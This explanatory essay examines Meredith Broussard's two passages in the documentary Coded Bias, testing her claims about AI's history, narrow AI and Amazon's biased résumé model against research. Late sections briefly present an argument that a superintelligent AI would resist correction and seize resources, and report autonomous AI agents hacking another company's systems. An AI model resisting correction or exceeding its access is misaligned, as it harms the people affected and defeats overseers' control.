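# Meredith Broussard in the documentary Coded Bias (2020)

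## What is Coded Bias, and what is Broussard's part in it?

Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) is about software that makes decisions about people, often without their knowledge. Its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab who found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on women with dark skin than on men with light skin. The film moves from her research to policing, housing, hiring and teaching, and researchers and campaigners explain what is happening in each. One of them is Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University. She speaks in two short passages, one on the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and one on a hiring model that Amazon engineers built.

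An algorithm is a set of steps for turning inputs into an output, though in the film the word mostly means software that scores or sorts people. Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats some groups worse than others.

### The white mask and Gender Shades

The story starts with an art project Buolamwini made in her first semester at the Media Lab, for a class in which students built things inspired by science fiction. It was a mirror that would lay another image, such as a lion or Serena Williams, over her reflection. The mirror needed software to track her face. In PBS's *Coded Bias*, the broadcast version of the film, she recalls that the software worked badly until she put on a white mask.

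Buolamwini looked for the reason in the data. In machine learning, programmers fit a program to examples, called training data, instead of writing every rule by hand. A face detector learns from pictures of faces and of other things. Many of the collections Buolamwini examined held mostly men and mostly people with lighter skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, turned the suspicion into a measurement. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft's product was among those they tested. Existing test sets were no use for the purpose, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for skin tone and for the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist settled each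 person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial systems that guess whether a face is male or female. These are the shares each system got wrong:

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
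| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, would have had no hint of this. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the sample but well over half of the errors. Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which might have explained the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were sharp, evenly lit and included people of both skin groups, and found the same pattern.

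None of the three companies said what training data it had used, so the study could not confirm Buolamwini's explanation in the film that skewed data produces skewed results, though it is a reasonable inference. The film also mentions Google when she lists the systems she looked at, but Google offered no public gender classifier at the time, and the study has no result for it.

The film moves rather freely between three different tasks. Face detection, which failed in front of the mirror, is finding that a picture contains a face. Gender classification is what *Gender Shades* tested. Police forces mostly want identification, matching a face to a particular person. The 34.7% is therefore an error rate for gender classification, not the rate at which a police camera picks out the wrong woman. *Gender Shades* left both detection and identification to later work.

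### From faces to everything else

The film nonetheless turns next to police use. In London, Kantayya follows the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which says that 98% of matches from police facial-recognition cameras pointed to an innocent person. She also films plainclothes officers stopping and fingerprinting a 14-year-old boy after a false match. In Brooklyn, tenants fight their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the building's doors. A Houston teacher with many excellent evaluations describes the scoring formula that rated him a bad teacher.

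The film also covers credit limits, health care, China's social credit scores and the risk scores that some American judges see before sentencing. A speaker objects that the questions behind the risk scores are proxies for race and class. A proxy is a piece of data that stands in for another, as when a women's college on a résumé indicates the applicant's sex. This matters in the Amazon case because a model can sort people by sex even if its data has no column for sex.

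The film follows Buolamwini to Washington, where she testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform on 22 May 2019. The committee's transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), records that she told members about the mask and about error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women. She asked for a moratorium on police use of the technology, and for federal agencies to disclose how they were using it. Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman, and Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, both called the field virtually unregulated.

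By this point accuracy is no longer the main complaint. Buolamwini says in the film that IBM improved its system after she shared her results, then adds that classifying her perfectly "just enables surveillance".

### Release and awards

The film had its world premiere in Park City, Utah, on 26 January 2020, according to the screening list in the *Coded Bias Awards* of the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to campaign on these issues. It played in the Sundance festival's U.S. Documentary Competition. A showing at the SXSW festival in Texas was cancelled along with the festival, according to Science & Film's *Shalini Kantayya Considers Algorithmic Justice in Coded Bias*. The pandemic also moved the national release to "virtual cinemas", online screenings through local theatres. WMM's *Coded Bias Opens in Theaters Nationwide*, a notice from the distributor, dates the opening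 at the Metrograph in New York to 11 November 2020 and the national opening to 18 November.

Television made the film available to many more people. ITVS's *Critically Acclaimed Coded Bias to Premiere on PBS* (2021) set the broadcast premiere for 22 March 2021, on the PBS documentary series *Independent Lens*. Netflix added the film on 5 April.

Descriptions of Broussard often mention an Emmy. *Coded Bias* was nominated for Outstanding Science and Technology Documentary at the News and Documentary Emmys, which are separate from the better-known awards for television drama and comedy. ITVS's *Independent Lens Documentaries Receive 4 News & Documentary Emmy® Award Nominations* (2022) announced the nomination on 28 July 2022. The nomination was for the film as a whole, not for anyone who appears in it. The film did not win, and the Emmys list CNN's *The Hunt for Planet B* as the winner.

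### Broussard before the film

Broussard came to the subject as a former programmer. She arrived at Harvard in 1991 as one of six undergraduate women studying computer science. She knew two of the others, and the remaining three, she later wrote, "felt like a rumor". Harvard Magazine's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* recounts this and connects her isolation to race as well as sex, because as a Black woman she could see nobody ahead of her whose career she could use as a model. She took her degree in English, then became a software developer at AT&T Bell Labs, where she built automated tests for the telephone network and worked on AI projects. The same isolation eventually drove her to leave that job for journalism.

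According to her NYU profile, *Meredith Broussard*, she also worked as a developer at the MIT Media Lab and as a features editor at the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. By 2018 she was an assistant professor at NYU's journalism institute, and MIT Press had just published her book *Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World*.

Broussard's comments on AI rely on two distinctions from the book. The first is between general AI, which would handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, and narrow AI, which does one task or a limited set of them. She classes every existing system as narrow. TLF Research's *Book Review* quotes her summary that general AI is "what we want" and narrow AI is "what we have".

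Broussard also distinguishes using computers from assuming they are the better choice. She calls the belief that technological solutions are superior to other solutions "technochauvinism." The Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’* (2018) presented technochauvinism as the book's central complaint. Broussard writes code and builds AI tools for investigative reporters, so she is unlikely to be hostile to computers, though the word can give that impression. She asks whether a computer is the right tool for the task, and accepts that it often is.

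### Why Kantayya wanted her

Kantayya found her subject through *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and a talk by Buolamwini, not through Broussard. In *Beyond Bias in AI with Shalini Kantayya*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, she says that she did not know what an algorithm was when she began, and that her picture of AI came from Steven Spielberg and Stanley Kubrick. At the premiere, according to Dana Kendall in *Now Streaming*, she said that most of what people know about AI comes from imaginings of the future. A documentary for that audience needs somebody to explain early on how real AI differs from AI in films, and Broussard had written a book that does this.

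Kantayya acknowledges her debt to Broussard most clearly in Cascade PBS's *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance and our Civil Rights* (2021), a public conversation with both women three days after the broadcast. She passed a technical question to Broussard, the person "who schooled me about so much of this technology". This may partly be courtesy, since Broussard was on the call and, on the podcast, Kantayya thanks the whole cast for schooling her. But in that podcast, with Broussard absent, Kantayya also returns to the subjects of Broussard's two passages: Amazon's hiring model and the 1956 meeting where mathematicians decided what AI was.

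Broussard told the same audience that she was a member of the Algorithmic Justice League and that she and O'Neil were friends before filming, so she was not an outside assessor of the others in the film. These ties don't make her claims less likely to be true, but they make agreement among the film's experts weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

Kantayya also cut Broussard's explanation that algorithmic systems rely on popularity, and that what is popular is not always good. She regretted the cut, telling the Cascade PBS audience that she had "agonized and agonized" over it. Broussard had made the same point to The Verge in 2018, citing racism and ramen burgers as things that are popular online but not good. A program can count clicks, purchases or followers but cannot measure quality directly, so designers use popularity as a proxy for quality.

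Kantayya thought the cut passage belonged with a scene in China, in which a young woman says that social credit scores save her the trouble of working out whom to befriend. Without the passage, viewers have to connect the scene to their own follower counts themselves. Much other material was also cut. In Independent Lens' *“Coded Bias” Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kantayya says the discarded footage would fill a series on health care, hiring and prison sentencing.

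### Which lines are hers

What survived the edit is brief. Broussard's two passages come to a little under 350 words, in a film of about 85 minutes.

The captions on PBS mark a change of speaker without naming anyone, so identifying Broussard's words takes some care. The first passage, of about 210 words, comes a few minutes in, between the white mask and Buolamwini's tests of commercial systems. It covers science-fiction robots, the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, and then the biases of the people who build technology, with film clips and news footage cut in. Harvard Magazine calls Broussard central to the film's account of AI's history. In an interview with the magazine, she spoke of the "small and homogeneous group of people" who decided what intelligence was, a phrase that also appears in the captions.

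The second passage, about 120 words long, comes later in the first half, just after a sequence on credit cards. The evidence for it is more direct. In Analytics India Magazine's *Interview with Meredith Broussard*, the interviewer asks her about two lines from the passage, treating them as hers. One is that AI systems make mathematical decisions, not ethical ones, and the other is that models that copy the present world will bring no social progress. She expands on both points in her answers.

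Nothing else in the film can be securely attributed to Broussard. No source names the speaker of a short explanation of machine learning that compares ordinary programming to a recipe. It may be Broussard, who teaches this kind of material professionally, but several other cast members could also have said it.

Anyone who knows Broussard from the publicity may be surprised that neither passage mentions facial recognition, the film's main subject, which she has discussed at length in interviews about the film. They may also be surprised that nobody in *Coded Bias* says "technochauvinism". The closest is a remark in the first passage that people have "imbued computers with all of this magical thinking", which expresses the same complaint without using the term.

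## What does Broussard say AI is, and does it hold up?

In her first passage, Broussard says people get their ideas of AI from Hollywood characters such as the Terminator, Commander Data and C-3PO. She calls robots that take over the world and think like human beings "totally imaginary". The AI that exists is narrow AI, she says, and "narrow AI is just math". She traces the field to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, where the people present got to decide what it was, and one faction took skill at games, chess above all, as proof of intelligence. Ideas that now seem normal, she argues, come from a small and homogeneous group, and people embed their unconscious biases, which everybody has, in the technology they build.

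Most of this condenses her 2018 book. Her doctoral thesis at the University of Westminster, *Investigating AI* (Broussard, 2025), reprints several pages of the book's introduction, including the Terminator reference, the contrast between Hollywood AI and existing AI, and the statement that narrow AI is "purely mathematical". The history comes from the book's chapter 6, "People Problems", which is largely about Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers. She writes that audiences at her talks asked about that chapter more than any other, and she ended up discussing it in *Coded Bias*.

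### Where the thinking robot came from

Films do shape what people expect of AI, as Kantayya found with her own ideas, but AI researchers helped shape what Hollywood showed. The clip just before Broussard starts speaking shows HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film on which Minsky advised. According to *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, a critical book on the field, science fiction amplified a vision of the future that AI enthusiasts celebrated. Thinking robots were imaginary in 2020, but researchers had been trying to build thinking machines for more than sixty years, which the passage doesn't mention.

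### What the Dartmouth meeting decided

John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the meeting in 1955, as a two-month study by ten men. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) quotes their founding conjecture, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". She objects that by calling this a conjecture they avoided supporting it or defining its terms. The proposal's topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. They did not include chess, although McCarthy's research plan mentioned learning to play games well.

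Broussard describes the setting of the Dartmouth meeting correctly. One participant, Ray Solomonoff, kept a list with about twenty entries, and everyone he named was a man. Only Solomonoff, McCarthy and Minsky stayed for the whole summer. Her figure of "maybe 100 people in the whole world" working on AI in that generation can only be a guess, though a reasonable one for a field that had just been named. Dick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the plaque at Dartmouth, which honours the meeting as the founding of AI as a research discipline. But work on thinking machines was already under way, and in 1950 Alan Turing had published his essay on whether machines can think.

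Whether these men "got to decide what the field was" depends on the period. The founders had real authority, and several went on to run the leading American laboratories. *The Male Gaze*, a chapter of Pamela McCorduck's memoir of early AI, names eleven researchers she admired, all men, though they include Raj Reddy, born in India, and Lotfi Zadeh, born in Baku. But the founders did not settle which methods won. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known early one, was not at Dartmouth, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of such machines that helped discourage research on them.

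### Chess as a test of intelligence

Some early AI researchers did treat chess as central to intelligence. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess was also practical to study because its rules are simple and its results are clear, yet it has far too many possible games for any machine to examine. Shannon had estimated about 10^120. A program therefore has to choose which moves to consider, and the three wanted to know how people do that.

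The claim that "intelligence was defined as the ability to win at these games" is too strong, even for the faction, because Newell and Simon considered mathematics as good a test as chess. They had come to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with Shaw, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem.

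It took 39 years for a computer to beat the world chess champion. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* describes the deciding game on 11 May 1997 between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, who had never lost an official match until he lost this one. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, which was hardly the core of human intellectual endeavour. Broussard told Harvard Magazine that AI's founders were wrong about intelligence "in a lot of ways", and chess is her best example.

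### Did computer scientists give up on general AI?

In the book's introduction, Broussard writes that people in computer science "gave up on general AI in the 1990s". This is about half right. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes a turn to probability and large data sets during the lean years of the 1990s and early 2000s, after decades of mostly disappointment. Many researchers stopped talking about human-level machines, but the ambition survived. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to pursue general AI, and OpenAI's charter, published in the same year as Broussard's book, makes general AI the company's central concern.

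She also writes that general AI "is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence (GOFAI)", which is a mistake. General AI is a goal, whereas GOFAI, a term the philosopher John Haugeland coined in 1985, is a method of applying explicit rules to symbols. Broussard has used that method for a narrow purpose herself. She describes the software she wrote to investigate textbook shortages in Philadelphia schools as a variation on an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human experts. Her mistake makes general AI look like an abandoned technique, although researchers have also pursued it with machine learning.

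### What "just math" can mean

The phrase can mean that AI runs on mathematics, that AI can do only narrow tasks, or that AI has no mind. Broussard seems to believe all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

AI does run on mathematics. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, splits a text into pieces called tokens and turns them into lists of numbers. It combines these with billions of other numbers, called weights, which were set during training, in a long series of calculations that gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is a helpful correction for somebody who pictures HAL, and Broussard has a democratic reason for offering it. In an interview with Vo (2023), in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, she calls AI "very complicated, beautiful math" and says that many people who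 make technology like to portray it as mysterious, partly to sell more of it. People who know that a decision came from a calculation may feel more able to challenge it.

None of this limits what the calculations can do. Deep Blue was mathematics, and so is a language model that can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form, so mathematics cannot explain why one system would be narrow and the other not. The economist DeLong (2025), in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, grants that a language model is a "roiling boil of linear algebra" but finds it astonishing that linear algebra can do so much.

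The mathematics also doesn't settle whether a machine could have a mind. Broussard writes of the computer that "It has no sentience, and it has no soul", and many philosophers would agree. John Searle argued that simulating thought doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Others hold that a mind consists in the right organisation of processes, whatever material carries them out. On that view equations are no obstacle, since they can describe the activity of neurons too. No experiment has decided between these positions. Even if Broussard is right, we can infer little from this about what machines can do, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without anyone supposing that it had a mind.

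### Is the AI of 2026 narrow?

When *Coded Bias* came out, experts commonly described all existing AI as narrow. As late as 2022, the essay *From So Simple a Beginning* described general AI as systems able to "range across widely differing tasks and contexts" and called them "the stuff of Hollywood films". But GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced four months after the film's premiere, had already made the narrow label harder to defend. The language model could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic without separate training for each.

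The leading models of late 2026 can handle widely differing tasks. Mathematics, which Simon and Newell used as a test alongside chess, shows how this changed. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One of them worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A year later, two general-purpose models, an experimental one from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini, each reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems in ordinary language.

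Gemini also takes in pictures, sound and video, and people use it to write software, translate and summarise books. These uses go beyond proofs, where a sceptic could say "just math" ought to do well. "Narrow" means built for a limited set of tasks, which doesn't describe these systems.

They do not clearly meet Broussard's definition of general AI either, since it requires the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do, and doing many of these tasks does not show that a system can do them all. The book extract *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) rejects this standard entirely, arguing that "thinking like a human" is the wrong thing to look for, and asks instead what labour a machine can produce. That question seems more useful, because Broussard's two categories leave no place for a system that can do many kinds of task but not all of them.

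### Imagined dangers and present harms

Broussard has changed her emphasis since the film, but not her position. In 2023 she told Vo that language models were "an impressive scientific achievement" and "fun to use for the first 20 minutes", and that she was willing to believe they were useful for something but did not yet know what. In a summary of her later appearance on the podcast Keen On America, AI is "dramatically disrupting the world" while it continues to compound inequality. This differs noticeably from her 2023 remark that no new technology trend will change everything fundamentally.

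To support her thesis, Broussard asked NotebookLM, a Google tool that summarises documents, to summarise each chapter of her book *Artificial Unintelligence* in October 2024. The book has an anecdote about kindergarteners who count the pockets in their classroom, which NotebookLM turned into children collecting pocket money. Broussard attributes this to such models choosing popular words over good ones, and she found that "pocket money" was a far more common search term than "pocket data". Her explanation is plausible, but search counts are not training data, and one error by a 2024 product cannot support her general verdict that the models "produce mediocrity, not excellence". By December 2026 that verdict is plainly wrong about mathematics, though people may still disagree about the models' prose.

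The remark about existential threats comes from the same exercise. NotebookLM had written that the book expresses hope for a future in which technology "enhances, rather than threatens, our lives". Broussard found this too dramatic, and replied that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". She supports this with a line from the book about how song recommendations work, a process she calls "procedural and unthreatening". That is true of song recommendations, but it doesn't address people's fears about much more capable systems.

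One of them is Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He told the podcaster Yascha Mounk that the title is a claim about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. He and Yudkowsky argue that developers cannot choose a modern AI's goals exactly, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. A system much more capable than people, with goals slightly different from the intended ones, would have reason to resist correction and to gather resources that people need. The argument does not depend on the system being conscious or hating anybody, so "it's just math" does not answer it. Soares was still making the case in March 2026, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

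Forecasts differ on how soon such systems might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), presented superintelligence as imminent, while the researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take considerably longer. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a reply to that scenario and to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, dismissed a superintelligent takeover as a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble. Such a takeover remains a hypothesis, but the capabilities it depends on have become much more plausible in the year since.

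Broussard's main reply is that conversation should centre on "the real harms that are being experienced by real people". She said this when Vo asked about the one-sentence letter in which 350 technology leaders warned of human extinction, and she cited a Rotterdam welfare-fraud algorithm that, in her account, simply picked out recent immigrants. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly holds that the promise of general AI is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society, and Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the apocalyptic talk of AI executives a misdirection. On 6 August 2026 Broussard was a keynote speaker at a conference for educators called "Against Tech Hype". The organisers' announcement, on the Social Science Research Council's *5th Annual Civics of Technology Online Conference*, treats both "AI boosters and AI doomers" as sources of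 hype, which fits what she has said for years.

Still, a danger can be both distracting and real. Barrett himself mentions an episode in July 2026 in which swarms of autonomous OpenAI agents hacked into another company's systems, which was both a present harm and a failure of control. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found evidence against the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), which reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about extinction worried more about extinction and no less about bias or misinformation. Legislators with limited time may behave differently, so Broussard could still be right about politics. In *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), Kagan-Kans warns that critics who mock or ignore AI's future leave others to decide it. Heidy Khlaaf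 of AI Now, in a November 2026 item on the institute's *Press* page, separates safety problems that established risk assessment can handle from extinction claims she considers unsubstantiated. Her position may suit Broussard's concerns better than a flat denial.

### From a homogeneous group to biased software

The passage ends with the claim that people embed their own biases in technology. For face analysis, the better-documented causes are unrepresentative collections of faces and, before *Gender Shades*, a lack of separate error rates for each group. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the same three companies' systems again in August 2018, for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from more than 20% at each company to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The companies' staff and their unconscious biases probably did not change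 much in those sixteen months, but *Gender Shades* had made the error rates public.

A more varied staff might have noticed the problem sooner, as Buolamwini did when the software failed on her own face. That is a reasonable inference about who thinks to run a test, and it does not depend on unconscious prejudice getting into code. Broussard tends to treat the two ideas as one. In the thesis she writes that the default reader "programmed into generative AI" is a software developer, demographically a white, upper-middle-class American man. The evidence she offers, the stilted style of NotebookLM's suggestions, is weak.

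Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores, and gave some of them unrepresentative training data. Biased predictions came mostly from that data. Women, engineers from minorities and those who scored low on a test of implicit bias did not write less biased programs than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved the results. This evidence suggests that a homogeneous team is a handicap, mainly because its members make similar errors.

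## What does Broussard say about Amazon's hiring model, and is she right?

In her second passage, Broussard says that some Amazon engineers decided to use AI to sort résumés, and that their model "rejected all résumés from women", turning down anyone who listed a women's college or a sport like women's water polo. She connects this to the shortage of women in powerful technical jobs, at Amazon and everywhere else, and says the machine "was simply replicating the world as it exists". She argues that such machines make mathematical decisions, not ethical ones, and that using them to copy today's world will bring no social progress.

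Broussard is right that the model was biased against women, but wrong that it rejected all of them. Her larger argument holds for models that copy past decisions, but it is much weaker for hiring models in general.

### What Reuters reported

Almost everything the public knows about the model comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 10 October 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon started building the programs in 2014, and its team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. One source said managers wanted an engine that would pick the top five out of 100 résumés for Amazon to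 hire.

Amazon trained the model on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The model penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

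The model gave some résumés a lower rating, which is not the same as rejecting them. A woman whose résumé included neither the word "women's" nor either of the two colleges would have avoided both penalties, though the verbs she used might still have affected her rating. Broussard also refers to any women's college, rather than the two that were penalised. Women's water polo is her own example, and it is fair because the phrase contains the penalised word. Her remark about how few women hold powerful technical jobs at Amazon is plausible, but Reuters noted that the company did not disclose how many of its technical staff were women.

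Others have made the same mistake. *Automating Discrimination*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, also says the algorithm rejected applicants, and wrongly describes the 500 models as 500 failed attempts. The American Civil Liberties Union was more careful, writing that the tool "downgraded" such résumés.

Broussard also doesn't mention that people made the hiring decisions. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool. Still, just seeing biased recommendations may be enough to do harm. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes research in which they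 changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate.

A news clip in Broussard's passage reports that Amazon abandoned the tool after discovering the bias. The order is right, but the clip leaves out the roughly two years between those events and a second reason for the decision. Amazon first edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, when executives had lost hope for the project. By then the tool was often recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the machine was "simply replicating" the world. It had learned a preference for men from the old résumés, but it reproduced Amazon's hiring poorly in most other respects.

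### How a penalty differs from a rejection

To see how such a penalty can arise, suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom have "women's" somewhere on their résumés.

| Résumé | Hired | Not hired | Odds of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "women's" | 4 | 96 | 0.042 |
| Does not contain it | 96 | 804 | 0.119 |

Dividing 0.042 by 0.119 gives an odds ratio of about 0.35. Logistic regression, a common type of model, gives each term a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. If nothing else on the résumés explains the difference, the weight for "women's" will be the natural logarithm of 0.35, about −1.05.

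An applicant whose other qualifications give her an even chance has odds of 1. The word multiplies her odds by 0.35, which lowers her probability to 0.35/1.35, or about 26%. This is a heavy penalty for having captained a team, but an excellent applicant with an otherwise 90% chance would still be far ahead of an average man, at about 76%.

Broussard's wording is closer to the truth if recruiters look only at the top-scoring applicants. If the cutoff is 80%, for example, and a woman with the penalized word on her résumé needs qualifications that would otherwise earn her 92%, recruiters will never see most such women near the cutoff. The penalty then has the same effect on them as a rejection.

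### Why deleting the word leaves the problem

Amazon's engineers could remove "women's" from the calculation, but they could not so easily remove everything that goes with it.

Suppose that softball appears on 75 of the 100 résumés with "women's", and that the company hired 3 of those 75 applicants. It also appears on 75 of the other 900 résumés, and the company hired 8 of those applicants. Within each group, the company hired softball players at the same rate as everyone else, so a model that uses both terms gives softball a weight of zero. If an engineer then deletes "women's", the model is left with only the combined figures, in which the company hired 11 of 150 softball players and 89 of the 850 other applicants, an odds ratio of about 0.68. The model now gives softball a weight of about −0.39, which lowers a predicted 50% chance of being hired to 40%, although softball itself never affected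 anyone's chances.

Softball has become a proxy for sex. The penalty is smaller than the original one, but real résumés contain thousands of other terms that can also act as proxies, including hobbies, colleges and verbs. Few of them look suspicious on their own. An engineer who removed every term that men and women use at different rates would also remove a lot of information about who can do the job.

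### The argument about social progress

Broussard has only a few seconds for the argument in the film. With the steps she explains elsewhere, it goes roughly like this:

1. A model fitted to past decisions learns whatever distinguished the people who succeeded from those who did not.
2. Past decisions partly reflect discrimination and unequal opportunity.
3. The model will therefore favour the kinds of people who succeeded before.
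4. The calculation measures how well the predictions fit the data, and nothing in it registers that a pattern is unjust.
5. An institution that follows the model will go on choosing the same kinds of people, so there will be no social progress.

When Analytics India Magazine asked her to elaborate, she gave mortgages as an example. She said the history of mortgage lending in the United States is one of racism and segregation, so a computer that learns from it will predict that future customers are mostly white. She added that the computer would not give mortgages to any Black or brown people, which repeats the mistake about Amazon. Past borrowers include Black people, so a model would be more likely to lower their chances than eliminate them. She also argued that putting past biases into code makes them hard to see and almost impossible to eradicate, especially if people believe the computer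 is always right.

"Social fairness and mathematical fairness are not the same thing," she told Harvard Magazine. The invented company may illustrate her point. It could require that two identical résumés always get the same score, whatever the name at the top. It could also require that the same share of women and men get interviews. Where women have had fewer chances to gain experience, the company usually cannot satisfy both rules, and someone has to decide on moral grounds which one it owes its applicants, because calculation cannot settle the question.

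But someone also decides what a model should predict, which data it learns from and what happens to the people with low scores. These are ethical choices too, so it does not follow from the fourth step that the results must be as unjust as the past.

### What designers can change

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested how a hiring model's design affects its choices. The study used the records of a Fortune 500 company that was choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The standard model ranked applicants by how likely the company was to hire them after an interview. The alternative gave extra credit for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same estimated chance, it ranked the one with the less certain estimate higher, and then learned from the result. It wasn't programmed to seek diversity, but a model's estimates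 tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in its data.

Of the people the company's recruiters chose to interview, 9.4% were Black or Hispanic. The standard model would have cut this to 4.2%, while the exploring model would have raised it to 24.3%. Both models also chose better candidates by the company's own standard. Li and colleagues estimated that the company would have hired 32% of the standard model's choices and 27% of the exploring model's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices. The models' figures are estimates from past records, since neither model was used in the company's hiring.

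The standard model hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in the way Broussard warns about, even as it improved the figure a company would probably watch. But both models chose a larger share of women than the recruiters had, so training on past outcomes doesn't always hurt the group one would expect.

A harder case for her argument is a model that was trained on past human decisions and then used in hiring. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers, one of the jobs for which Amazon's tool had failed. The company trained a model to predict who would pass its interviews, then let it override experienced screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates whom only the model chose were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both the model and the screeners chose. The interviewers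 did not know whether the model or a screener had selected a candidate. The model's additional candidates included more women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges, and they were more productive once hired.

Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were inconsistent as well as biased. A screener who usually passes over people from lesser-known colleges will sometimes let one through, perhaps because of a good mood or a slow afternoon. If those people do well, their results enter the data and the model can learn what the screeners missed. If this is right, a model will codify the bias or make it worse when screeners almost never give a group a chance, because it has little to learn from. Inconsistent screening also won't help if the interviewers themselves mark a group down heavily enough.

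This was one job at one location of one company, so it cannot show that hiring models usually help women. But it does show that the third step of Broussard's argument can fail in practice. Her sentence in the film is still true in a narrow sense, because she says only that we will make no progress *if* we use models to replicate the world as it is, and Cowgill's company used its model to find people its screeners had overlooked. A viewer could easily miss that "if", because it comes right after a story in which the machine rejects every woman.

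Cowgill also shows why a model's weights can mislead. A negative weight may still help the people it applies to, if human screeners had penalised them even more. Reuters reported that Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's", but reported no comparison with Amazon's recruiters. That doesn't excuse the penalty, but we can't tell from the story whether the tool or the recruiters would have been fairer to women.

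### Which uses to refuse

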